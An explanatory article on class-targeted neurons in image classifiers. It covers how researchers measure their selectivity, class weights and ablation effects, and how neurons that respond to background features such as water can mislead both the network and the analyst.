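# Class-targeted neurons in image classifiers: how they are found and visualized, and what happens when they respond to the background

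## What a class-targeted neuron is

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as otter, daisy or ambulance. It computes these scores through layers of neurons, small units that each turn their inputs into an output called the activation. A class-targeted neuron is closely tied to a single class. It may respond mostly to images of that class, it may raise the class's score, or the network may stop recognizing the class when the neuron is switched off. Researchers look for these neurons because they are among the few parts of a network that a person can hope to name. Naming them is often difficult because images of a class can share a background as well as an object. Photographs of otters usually contain water, so a neuron tied to the otter class may respond to fur, to water, or to both.

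### From the image to the class score

A neuron in the simplest kind of network multiplies each activation of the previous layer by a weight, a number learned in training, and adds up the results. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy example with incoming activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, the sum is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of about −3.02. Many networks then apply ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the two neurons output 0.666 and 0.

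Most of the classifiers in this field are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The result is a map of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. A layer has many filters, and the map from each one is called a channel. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in it. Studies of class-targeted neurons mostly use the whole channel, often under the name "unit". From here on, "neuron" means a whole channel.

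To compare a neuron's response to an otter with its response to a daisy, one needs a single number per image, and pooling supplies it. Global average pooling takes the mean of a channel over all its positions, which keeps how much of the pattern the image contains and throws away where it was. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe networks in which this step comes right after the last convolutional layer. The pooled numbers then form the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. In ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, it has 2,048 neurons. One more weighted sum turns them into a score for each class:

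$$z_k = \sum_j w_{kj} h_j + b_k$$

Here $k$ is a class and $j$ runs over the neurons of the penultimate layer. The activation of neuron $j$ for a given image is $h_j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to class $k$, which is the same for every image. The bias $b_k$ is a constant for each class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on how well their networks classified images. The logit of class $k$ is $z_k$. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

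Neuron $j$ adds $w_{kj} h_j$ to the score of class $k$ on this image. After ReLU and averaging, $h_j$ cannot be negative, so the sign of the weight determines whether the neuron raises or lowers the score. Each neuron is in the sum for every class, with a different weight for each. The choice between two classes depends on the logit gap, the difference between their logits.

This description is exact only for the penultimate layer. A neuron in an earlier layer reaches the logits through other layers, and its effect depends on the image and on what the other neurons are doing. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from neuroscience to separate a neuron's input from its effect. A neuron's receptive field is what it responds to in the input, and its projective field is what it does to the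 output. The paper estimated how hidden neurons in ResNet-50 affect the highest logit and found both positive and negative effects. So a neuron can be very active on an image and still lower the score of the class the network chooses, which a map of its activation would not show.

Four image collections come up repeatedly. The sizes of the two large ones are from *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018).

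- ImageNet: 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 object classes.
- Places: 1.6 million training photographs in 365 scene classes, such as bedroom or waterfall.
- CIFAR-10: very small colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes.
- Imagenette: ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, for quick experiments.

### Three things the term can mean

Neither "class-targeted" nor any related term is settled. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) use the term class selectivity in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) use "class-relevant units" in *Linking in Style*. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides neurons into "class-dominant" and "bias-dominant" ones. Researchers also measure different things, and at least three different facts about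 a neuron could justify calling it class-targeted.

A class-targeted neuron may be one that responds mostly to one class. This can be measured by averaging the neuron's activation over the images of each class and comparing the highest average with the rest. The selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues runs from 0, for a neuron with the same average for all classes, to 1, for a neuron that is active for only one class. Neurons with high values are mostly deep in the network. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) reports none in the shallow layers of an ImageNet classifier. They begin to appear in the layer conv3, where about 5% of neurons are "quite class selective". Such measurements don't show what later layers do with the activation.

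The neuron may have a large weight for the class, $w_{kj}$ in the formula above. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues interpret this weight as the neuron's importance for the class. But a large weight has no effect when the neuron is inactive. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore multiply the weight by the neuron's mean activation over the images that the network assigns to the class, and keep the five neurons with the highest products.

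A neuron may also be called class-targeted because the network recognizes the class less accurately without it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means setting the neuron's output to zero, running the test images again and comparing the accuracy on each class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained an older network called AlexNet on Places and ablated a neuron that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on *youth hostel* fell by 23 points and on *bedroom* by 15. The overall figure changed little because the test has 365 classes of equal size, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by about 0.06 points.

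One might expect the three to go together, and sometimes they do. It is easy to see how they come apart.

A neuron can respond selectively to a class without affecting the classifier's output. Suppose a neuron is active only for otter whiskers. If a dozen other neurons already distinguish otters, training may leave this one with a weight near zero on the otter logit, and removing it then changes nothing. For many neurons in real networks, selectivity is a poor guide to effect. In a small network for handwritten digits, Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.095 between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it, and removing a highly selective neuron often did almost no damage. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that removing one neuron at a time can mislead when several neurons do the same job, since each looks dispensable while the others are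 in place.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) contains a good example of a neuron that has a large weight for a class without being selective for it. Neuron 595 of the paper's network responds to flowers. Measured by weight times mean activation, it is important for *daisy* and also for *monarch butterfly*, because monarchs sit on flowers, so it is not exclusive to either class. Although it contributes to the daisy logit, the network might still recognize daisies without it if other neurons also respond to petals.

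The bed neuron is an example of the remaining combination. Removing it makes the network much worse at recognizing two classes, but it responds to beds in any room, so it isn't specific to any one class. It also has no class weights as the formula defines them, because it is in a convolutional layer with several more layers between it and the logits.

Cases like these are probably common, because classes share parts. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) shows the four neurons most relevant to *strawberry* in a middle layer of the GoogLeNet network. One detects red objects, two detect dots or bumps, and one detects natural objects with a triangular outline. None of them detects strawberries specifically, but together they respond to a strawberry's color, texture and shape.

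Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared two of the criteria on the same neurons. They scored every neuron for how selectively it responds to a class and for how selectively removing it harms recognition of a class, then coloured a two-dimensional map of all neurons by each score in turn. The colourings did not match, and the team concluded that no single metric describes a neuron's role. The networks were small, with ten classes each, and the comparison was largely by eye, so the result suggests that the criteria can disagree but doesn't establish how much.

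A careful study can select neurons by one criterion and check them by another. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), which examines an audio network, selects "class-specific neurons" by their activations and then switches them off. This affects the corresponding music genres more than switching off random neurons does. Even in this study, "class-specific" does not always mean specific to one class, since one of the tests switched off 26 neurons that *classical* and *jazz* share.

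### Where the background comes in

These criteria don't determine what a neuron responds to in the image. The usual terms for describing that come from Singla and Feizi. A core feature is a visual pattern that is always part of the object, such as an otter's fur. A spurious feature is likely to occur with the object but isn't part of it; their example is fingers for the class *band aid*. A background feature is a spurious feature in the scene around the object, such as the water around an otter. Some spurious features, such as fingers, are not really background.

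Whether a feature or neuron is core or spurious also depends on the class. Wang and colleagues note that water is spurious for *otter* but not for *lakeshore*, and their flower neuron is core for the daisy and spurious for the butterfly. They had people judge 5,000 pairs of a class and an important neuron across all of ImageNet, and the judges found 630 of the pairs, spread over 357 classes, to be spurious.

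"The neuron responds to the background" can describe three quite different situations.

The network may actually use the background to recognize the class. *UNBOX* (2026) reports a classifier that relies on the surrounding vegetation rather than the flower's shape to recognize *daisy*. The method uses only output probabilities, so it shows how the whole classifier behaves but doesn't identify any neuron responsible. *DiG-IN* (2023) examines individual neurons more directly by generating altered versions of a photograph. For a neuron tied to *fiddler crab*, the version that maximizes the neuron's activation has more sand, and the version that minimizes it has none. Some such features are strong enough that the classifier assigns the class label even when the object is absent.

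A neuron may also respond to a mix of object and background. *Deephys* (2023) describes a neuron in the penultimate layer of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Its top-activating images (the images in a dataset to which it responds most strongly) show animals or birds in water. These images alone don't show whether the neuron responds only when both the animal and the water are present, or responds to either one and most strongly to both together.

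In the remaining case, the neuron ignores the background, which appears in its top-activating images only because it accompanies the object. These images are whole photographs, so if a neuron responds only to ducks' bills, its top images will still be full of ponds. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) lists this ambiguity as a drawback of the method. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that activation maximization separates the causes of a response from what merely correlates with them. Activation maximization optimizes an image to make the neuron's activation as large as possible. The 2017 paper shows the two kinds of image side by side for some neurons, one of which is captioned "Buildings—or sky?".

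A neuron that responds to the background can also be mistaken for one that responds to the object. Singla and Feizi show a neuron whose heatmap, an overlay that marks the pixels behind the activation, covers both a cougar and some wires. When they altered the photograph to raise the activation further, the wires grew stronger rather than the cougar. Someone who saw only the photograph and the heatmap could have labeled it a cougar neuron.

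What can tell these situations apart is a test that changes the object and the background separately and reads the neuron's activation each time. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, do one half of this: they have a generative model edit a concept out of an image and measure how far the neuron's activation drops. For a duck on a pond, the full test would come out like this:

| Edit | Neuron responds to the duck only | Neuron needs duck and water | Neuron responds to the water only |
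|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the water, keep the duck | activation holds | activation falls | activation falls |
| Remove the duck, keep the water | activation falls | activation falls | activation holds |

A neuron that responds to either the duck or the water would keep some of its activation when only one of them is removed, and lose all of it only when both are gone.

None of these readings establishes that the network uses the water to recognize ducks. To test that, one has to change the water, keep the duck the same, and measure the duck logit or the accuracy on ducks. The two kinds of reading can disagree, for example when a neuron responds only to water but has almost no weight on *duck*, so that any reliance on water runs through other neurons. The neuron's weight on *duck*, or an ablation, would show whether it is involved.

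Edited images can look unlike anything in the network's training data, so a drop in the score may reflect how unusual the image is. Wang and colleagues therefore use natural photographs, comparing otters in water with the rarer otters on land. This avoids editing artefacts but gives less control, since an otter on land probably also differs in pose, lighting and how much of its body is visible.

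## Measuring which classes a neuron responds to

The easiest way to look for class-targeted neurons is to run labelled images through the network, preferably images it did not see in training, and record every neuron's activation for each image, pooled to a single number. Researchers then average these numbers over all the images in each class. For an ImageNet classifier, this gives 1,000 averages per neuron, and researchers must decide how uneven they have to be before the neuron counts as tied to a class.

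### The selectivity index

The usual summary is the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{m_{\max} - m_{\text{rest}}}{m_{\max} + m_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $m_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation for its preferred class, the one with the highest mean, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation over all the other classes. The index depends only on the ratio of $m_{\max}$ to $m_{\text{rest}}$. A ratio of 3 gives an index of 0.5, a ratio of 19 gives 0.9, and a ratio of 99 gives 0.98.

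The 0-to-1 range holds only if activations can't be negative. Some newer networks replace ReLU with functions that can output negative values, and then the denominator can shrink to zero or change sign. *Feature contamination* (2024), which measures selectivity in two versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, therefore puts absolute values in the denominator. It also replaces $m_{\text{rest}}$ with the mean over all classes, including the preferred one. With that change, a neuron active for only one of ten classes scores about 0.82 instead of 1, so index values from different papers are not always comparable.

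A more serious problem is that $m_{\text{rest}}$ is an average over so many classes that strong responses to a few of them barely raise it. A neuron that responds equally to 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and never to the other 900 still has an index of 0.82. An index that high therefore shows only that the neuron doesn't respond to most classes, and it may not prefer any single class.

The index can also be too low. Morcos and colleagues point out that a neuron carrying a little information about every class would score poorly. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and reached similar conclusions. But when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training, the selectivity index fell while mutual information rose.

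### Hits, false alarms and precision

Another approach treats the neuron as a detector that "fires" on an image when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of the class's images on which the neuron fires. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other images on which it fires. Precision is the share of images that belong to the class among those on which the neuron fires.

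These can give a very different impression from the index. For example, a neuron might output 1 on 90% of its class's images and 1% of all other images, and 0 on the rest, in a dataset of 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | (0.90 − 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.01) | 0.98 |
| Hit rate | 900 of 1,000 images of the class | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 9,990 of 999,000 other images | 1% |
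| Precision | 900 of the 10,890 images that activate the neuron | 8% |

The neuron's index is nearly perfect, yet 92% of the images that activate it belong to other classes. Those classes together have 999 times as many images as the target class, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. With ten classes instead of 1,000, the same neuron would have the same index but a precision of 91%. To reach 75% precision with 1,000 classes at the same hit rate, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%.

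Real activations are graded, so precision also depends on the threshold. Many neurons with very low precision at a low threshold have very high precision when it is raised until only a few dozen images remain. This lowers the hit rate, because most images of the class then fall below the threshold.

A ranked-activation curve plots a neuron's activations across images from highest to lowest, without requiring a threshold. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* draws these curves for the 400 highest-ranking images of each neuron. Some curves stay almost flat because the neuron responds strongly to nearly anything, while others drop steeply after the first few images. A steep curve shows that a neuron is selective, but the points must be coloured by class to show whether it is selective for a class.

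### The search for object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied these measures to the same neurons. Earlier papers had disagreed about how selective hidden neurons are, and the team suspected that the measures were part of the reason. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the responses of 5,210 neurons in its last three hidden layers. These layers are conv5, a convolutional layer where each neuron outputs a map, and fc6 and fc7, where each neuron outputs a single number.

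By the lenient measures, many of the network's neurons are specialized for a class. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons examined had an index above 0.9. To measure precision, the team took the 60 images that activated each neuron most and calculated the share that belonged to the most common class among them. Fourteen fc7 neurons had a precision above 0.9. An earlier paper, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015), had used a threshold of only 0.75 for calling a neuron an object detector.

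The strict measures gave the opposite result. No neuron responded more strongly to every image of one class than to every image outside it, which was the team's criterion for a "grandmother cell". The team then relaxed the test to measure the share of a class's images that ranked above every image from other classes. The best neuron in the network scored 8%. It responds most strongly to monarch butterflies and has an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. A single mislabelled photograph among the 720,000 can ruin a neuron's score on this test, but allowing 5% false alarms produced a similar pattern.

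The measures give different results for one fc6 neuron, which would look like a monarch detector to anyone who saw only its top images. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are monarchs, and its index is 0.92. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset. The rest are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 monarchs don't activate the neuron at all.

Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which each neuron's hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by the most. They call this difference informedness. The highest value was 0.91, for another monarch neuron, which is possible only if the neuron fires on at most 9% of the other images. The paper gives this neuron a "false alarm rate" above 99%, but that figure is the share of firing images that aren't monarchs, or one minus precision. Only about one image in 580 here is a monarch, so, as with the invented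 neuron, false alarms can far outnumber hits even when the false-alarm rate is low. A 9% rate would mean some 65,000 false alarms, or about 98% of the images above the threshold, which is slightly below the published figure.

The measures also barely agree on which neurons are selective. The index and precision correlated at 0.38, and every other pair of selectivity measures had a lower correlation. The neuron with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 among its top 100 images. Another neuron had an index of 0.81 for both *maypole* and *chainsaw*, but the most common class among its top images was *orangutan*. In each layer, the average index for the second-best class was almost as high as for the best.

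The team generated 100 images per neuron by activation maximization and asked paid volunteers whether each set had an object, animal or place in common. For fewer than 5% of the neurons in conv5 and fc6, at least 80% of the volunteers said yes. For one of these neurons, the volunteers saw dogs and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the index picked *monitor* as its class.

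A smaller check covered GoogLeNet and VGG-16, another older convolutional network. An earlier project had labelled some of their neurons bus detectors because their activation maps overlap with the outlines of buses in annotated images. The check used 100,000 images, including 300 photographs of buses. These neurons responded to nearly all the bus photographs, but also to many of the other images. One of the best responded to 99% of the bus photographs and 64% of the other images. Precision among the 100 images with the highest activations was below 0.6 for every neuron.

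Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of definition, and their conclusion depends heavily on that definition. Even their more lenient definition requires more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. For monarchs in this dataset, a neuron would have to respond to half of the monarch images and to fewer than one in 1,100 of the others. That is a demanding standard for one neuron when the network can combine thousands. When the hypothetical neuron fires, the probability of its class rises from 0.1% to 8%, so it is very useful evidence for the class even though it is a bad detector. The results therefore rule out hidden neurons in AlexNet that recognize a class on their own, but some hidden neurons could still help a great deal in recognizing one.

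### From early layers to late ones

Selectivity rises with depth on nearly every measure. In AlexNet, the mean index is 0.49 in conv5 and about 0.85 in fc6 and fc7. Part of that increase may occur because neurons in the later layers output zero for most images, since Gale and colleagues found that the index depends heavily on the proportion of zeros.

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* uses a different index, based on how many classes appear among a neuron's 100 top-activating images. The index is 1 if all the images belong to one class and 0 if each belongs to a different one. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of the network in that study, more than half of the neurons score above 0.6, though a score of 0.6 still corresponds to about 40 classes among the 100 images. About a fifth of the layer's neurons have fewer than 20 classes. Selectivity tends to increase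 with depth, but there are exceptions, such as a neuron for digital clocks in the second layer.

Early neurons mostly distinguish groups of classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* displays a layer as a heatmap with a row for each class, a column for each neuron, and colour for the mean response. To find neurons for a group such as wheeled vehicles, the paper divides the 25th percentile of a neuron's responses inside the group by the 75th percentile of its responses outside it. A neuron scores well only if it responds to most vehicles and to little else. In GoogLeNet, neurons that single out wheeled vehicles appear in a later layer. An early layer has none, though some of its neurons separate broader groups. Several of the vehicle neurons also respond strongly to mammals, apparently because a car and a four-legged animal have a similar pose when seen from the side.

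In the same paper, these responses settle within the first two passes through the training data in early layers and take much longer in later layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity in early and intermediate layers rises sharply in the first few passes, soon drops, and then returns to a level typical of each layer. Measuring only the finished network misses this early rise and drop.

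Most of this evidence comes from networks that are now old and small. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied vision models of up to 5 billion parameters. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which recur in separately trained models. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart by correlation over 50,000 generated images. In larger models, these shared neurons respond to narrower sets of features, while the rest remain less selective. A model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many shared ones. The study concerns selectivity for visual features in general, so it doesn't show that larger models have more class-targeted neurons. But it suggests that an average over a whole layer will describe large models badly, because it mixes two populations whose selectivity diverges as models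 grow.

### ChannelExplorer

Summarizing a neuron with a single number hides its responses to individual images, where the interesting failures often appear. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents an interactive tool that keeps the individual images visible. The tool reduces each channel to one number per image, by default the sum of its stronger activations, and offers three views of a layer.

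- A scatterplot places images with similar activations near each other, so one can see in which layer two classes separate.
- A similarity matrix takes the most active channels for each of two images and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either list.
- A heatmap has a row for each channel and a column for each image, with the images grouped by class. A channel that responds to one class and no other appears as a stripe across that group.

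The first case study used the last convolutional layer of InceptionV3, a successor of GoogLeNet. Bison shared many active channels with oxen, and ibex with bighorn sheep. When the team loaded more images, the oxen split into muskoxen and bulls, and the bison split into those in cold surroundings and those in hot ones. The bison split suggests that backgrounds such as snow or dry grass affect the activations even in this late layer, although winter coats could contribute too. Adding the two extra classes and retraining the final layer left accuracy unchanged. A similar analysis of a network that sharpens low-resolution pictures grouped orangutans with Persian cats, probably because both are furry.

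In another case study, images from *tiger cat*, a class of domestic cats, formed two clusters in the late layers. One cluster consisted of mislabelled tigers. The researchers also ranked channels by how far apart they place the classes. Some of the lowest-ranked channels responded to a corner or the border of every image. Removing the lowest-ranked 74% did not reduce the network's accuracy on ImageNet. In the last case study, 100 scenes from the image generator Stable Diffusion separated into natural and urban groups.

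In a small evaluation, nine graduate students used the tool on 25 images from five classes. They disagreed widely about which layers were responsible for a confusion. All of them picked unhelpful channels from the bottom half of the heatmap, and removing those channels changed nothing. This only weakly supports their choices, because removing many of the bottom channels has no effect anyway.

Stripes can also mislead. With five images from each of five classes, the invented neuron from the table would have about an 82% chance of not activating on any of the 20 images from the other classes. It would then look exclusive to one class, even though 92% of the images that activate it in the full dataset belong to other classes. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse can happen too, since a channel that looks useless for sharks, cats and dogs may matter for a class that nobody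 loaded.

### The cause of a response and its use

All of these measures attach one label to a whole photograph. Suppose that 90% of duck photographs contain water and 1% of other photographs do. A neuron that responds only to water then has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% for *duck*, the same as the neuron in the table. A neuron that responds to bills could also have these rates, and more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish the two neurons. This could happen in practice, because *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* found that background features help distinguish whole groups of classes, including fishes and geological formations.

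The measures also don't show whether the output uses the response. The index can be computed without a classifier, and *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) applies it to image encoders that learn without class labels. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that finding selective neurons is therefore weak evidence about how a network works, and that a useful hypothesis has to predict the effect of interfering with them. They point to experiments that switch such neurons off or train networks to have fewer of them, and suspect that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring". Examining the class weights of the penultimate layer is a less disruptive first step.

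## Reading a neuron's weight on each class

In ResNet-50, each of the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer has one weight for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Reading these weights requires no images, but interpreting them is harder because the prediction depends on how the class scores compare. A neuron that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the prediction.

### The logit gap

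For a given image, the logits of two classes $a$ and $b$ are weighted sums of the same activations. Subtracting one from the other gives the logit gap:

$$z_a - z_b = \sum_j (w_{aj} - w_{bj})\,h_j + (b_a - b_b)$$

Neuron $j$ adds $(w_{aj} - w_{bj})\,h_j$ to the gap $z_a - z_b$. If its two weights are equal, it adds nothing, however strongly it fires. After the softmax, the ratio of class $a$'s probability to class $b$'s is $e^{z_a - z_b}$, regardless of the other classes' scores.

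Suppose a classifier with zero biases has four neurons, which respond to bills, water, feathers and red combs. A photograph of a duck on water produces activations of 1, 1.2, 2 and 0.1, in that order. A duck on grass produces the same activations, except that the water neuron's is 0. A hen beside water produces 0.1, 1.2, 2 and 0.9. The table gives the invented weights and how much each neuron adds to the difference between the duck and hen scores.

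| Neuron | Duck weight | Hen weight | Difference | Duck on water | Duck on grass | Hen beside water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Water | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Feathers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red comb | −1 | 2 | −3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| **Gap** | | | | **5.2** | **2.2** | **0.55** |

The feathers neuron has the highest activation in all three photographs, but it adds 1 to both logits, so it doesn't change the gap between them. The water neuron accounts for 3.0 of the 5.2 gap for the duck on water. When the duck is on grass, the network still predicts *duck*, but the ratio of the two probabilities drops from about 180 to 9.

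For the hen, the comb neuron lowers the gap by 2.7 and the water neuron raises it by 3.0, so the network predicts *duck*. Without the water neuron, the gap would be −2.45 and the network would correctly predict *hen*. Any water activation above 0.98 causes the mistake. The network classifies both ducks correctly with or without the water neuron, so a test with only ducks would miss the problem.

The weights don't show that water is background. The bill and water neurons have the same difference of 2.5, and only the names in the first column distinguish them. The neurons in a real network aren't labeled, so researchers have to find out what each one responds to.

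### Class activation maps and class-specific units

In their 2015 work on networks with average pooling, Zhou and colleagues used the class weights both to locate the evidence for a class in an image and to pick out neurons. Pooling and the weighted sum are both linear, so one can do them in the opposite order. Each neuron's map is multiplied by the neuron's weight on the class, and the weighted maps are added position by position:

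$$M_k(x,y) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,f_j(x,y)$$

Here $f_j(x,y)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at one position, and $M_k$ is the class activation map. Its average over all positions is the logit of class $k$ when the bias is zero, so the map shows how much each region adds to the score. The map for *hen* is brightest on the head, and the map for *barbell* is brightest on the plates. For the same photograph of a domed building, the *dome* map highlights the round upper part and the *palace* map highlights the flat lower part.

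To get these maps, the team removed the last layers of existing networks, added a convolutional layer and average pooling, and trained the networks further. This lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points in most cases. The maps have only about 14 by 14 positions, but they locate objects fairly well. The team drew a box around the largest bright region and allowed five guesses per image. For 37.1% of test images, none of the best network's guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. AlexNet, trained with boxes that people had drawn, failed on 34.2%.

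For each class, Zhou and colleagues ranked the neurons of the last convolutional layer by these same weights, $w_{kj}$, and called the highest ones "class-specific units". They looked at the images that activate each unit most, cropped to the unit's receptive field. For *lakeland terrier*, the top units detect dog faces and body fur. In a network trained on Places, the top units for *living room* detect sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for *classroom* detect blackboards, chairs and tables. They compare the network to a "bag of words", in which each unit is a word and each class is a combination of words.

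These examples cover three classes from each of two datasets. The "class-specific" units can detect concepts that are not exclusive to one class. For example, table detectors rank near the top for both *living room* and *classroom*. A single neuron with the same large weight on both would count as class-specific for each, but it would not help the classifier tell them apart.

### Why a single weight can mislead

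Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, show that even the sign of a class weight can be arbitrary. Adding the same constant $\delta$ to all of one neuron's class weights raises every logit by $\delta h_j$, so the gaps between logits and the softmax probabilities stay the same. Subtracting 2 from both water weights in the example would leave −0.5 for *duck* and −3 for *hen*. Water would still add 3.0 to the gap for a duck on water, but because its duck weight would be negative, a class activation map for *duck* would show the pond as evidence against ducks.

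*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows more generally that adding any single function of the image to all the logits doesn't change the training loss, and concludes that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which predates both papers, makes a simple correction by subtracting the neuron's mean weight over all classes from each of its weights. The predictions stay the same, and a neuron with equal weights for all classes gets a score of zero, as it should. In the example, the weights for feathers become 0 for both classes, and those for water become 1.25 for *duck* and −1.25 for *hen*, whichever version of the weights one starts from.

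In many trained networks, the correction probably changes little. For one image, the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to $w_{kj}$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h_j$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $p_k$ and the $y_k$ each sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero and plain gradient descent leaves a neuron's mean weight unchanged. With 1,000 randomly initialized weights, that mean starts near zero, and the common penalty on large weights shrinks it further. Other training methods, such as Adam, don't guarantee that the mean stays near zero.

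Oh and Noh go further than centring and train a second output layer as a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class. The rest of the network stays frozen, and the original layer still makes the predictions. To test the resulting maps, they kept the parts of an image that a map highlights, dimmed the rest, and measured the change in the class score. The new layer improved the result in 35 of 40 such comparisons on birds and cars. On ImageNet, object localization improved for some combinations of network and method and worsened slightly for others. The new layer has a different training objective as well as different weights, so the gains don't show how much arbitrary shifts had distorted the old maps.

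### Weight times mean activation

Ranking neurons by their weight on a class does not account for how active each neuron is. On duck photographs, a neuron with a weight of 3 on the duck class and a mean activation of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the average duck logit, while a neuron with a weight of 0.5 and a mean activation of 2 adds 1.

The size of a weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, its activations grow tenfold but every class score stays the same. The neuron would then fall far down a ranking by weight, even though the product of weight and activation wouldn't change.

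The product has a direct meaning too. Because the weight is constant, averaging the logit formula over a set of images gives

$$\bar z_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\bar h_j + b_k$$

where the bars mark averages. As Moayeri and colleagues note in *Spuriosity Rankings*, the product is the neuron's average contribution to the class logit. The contributions of all the neurons, plus the bias, add up to the average logit exactly. This is the ranking behind the five neurons per class in *Salient ImageNet*. Unless training has restricted each class to a few weights, the other 2,043 neurons contribute as well, and together they may matter more than the top five.

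Singla and Feizi chose this ranking over an earlier one based on how well a neuron's activation predicts the network's mistakes. A network can use the background to classify every image of a class correctly, which leaves no mistakes to predict. Their average covers the images that the network assigns to the class, so the hen beside water would be included in the average for ducks.

Even the product concerns only one class's logit, and ranking neurons by it can give a different order than comparing two classes would. Suppose nine in ten duck photographs and one in ten hen photographs contain water, with all other activations as before.

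| Neuron | Average contribution to the duck logit, on ducks | Average contribution to the duck-minus-hen gap, on ducks | The same for the gap, on ducks minus on hens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Water | 1.62 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Feathers | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red comb | −0.1 | −0.3 | 2.4 |

The bill neuron adds the most to the duck logit, and the feather neuron also looks useful. For the gap between the duck and hen logits, the water neuron ranks above the bill neuron, and the feather neuron no longer looks useful. But a neuron that adds the same amount to the gap on every photograph only biases the classifier towards one class. The last column therefore shows how much more each neuron adds to the gap on ducks than on hens, on average, which is $(w_{aj} - w_{bj})$ times the difference between its mean activations on the two classes.

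By this measure, the red comb neuron contributes as much as the water neuron to telling hens from ducks, even though it barely responds to ducks and ranks last in the other two columns. A neuron needs both unequal weights and unequal responses to separate two classes. If water appeared as often in hen images as in duck images, the water neuron's entry would be zero, even with the same weights.

### Comparing a class with its closest rival

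*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the logit gap to make class activation maps. It builds on Grad-CAM, an extension of class activation mapping that replaces the class weight with a gradient. The gradient measures how much the logit would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. For the last convolutional layer of a network with average pooling, the gradient equals the class weight up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM also works for earlier layers, where the gradient can differ from image to image.

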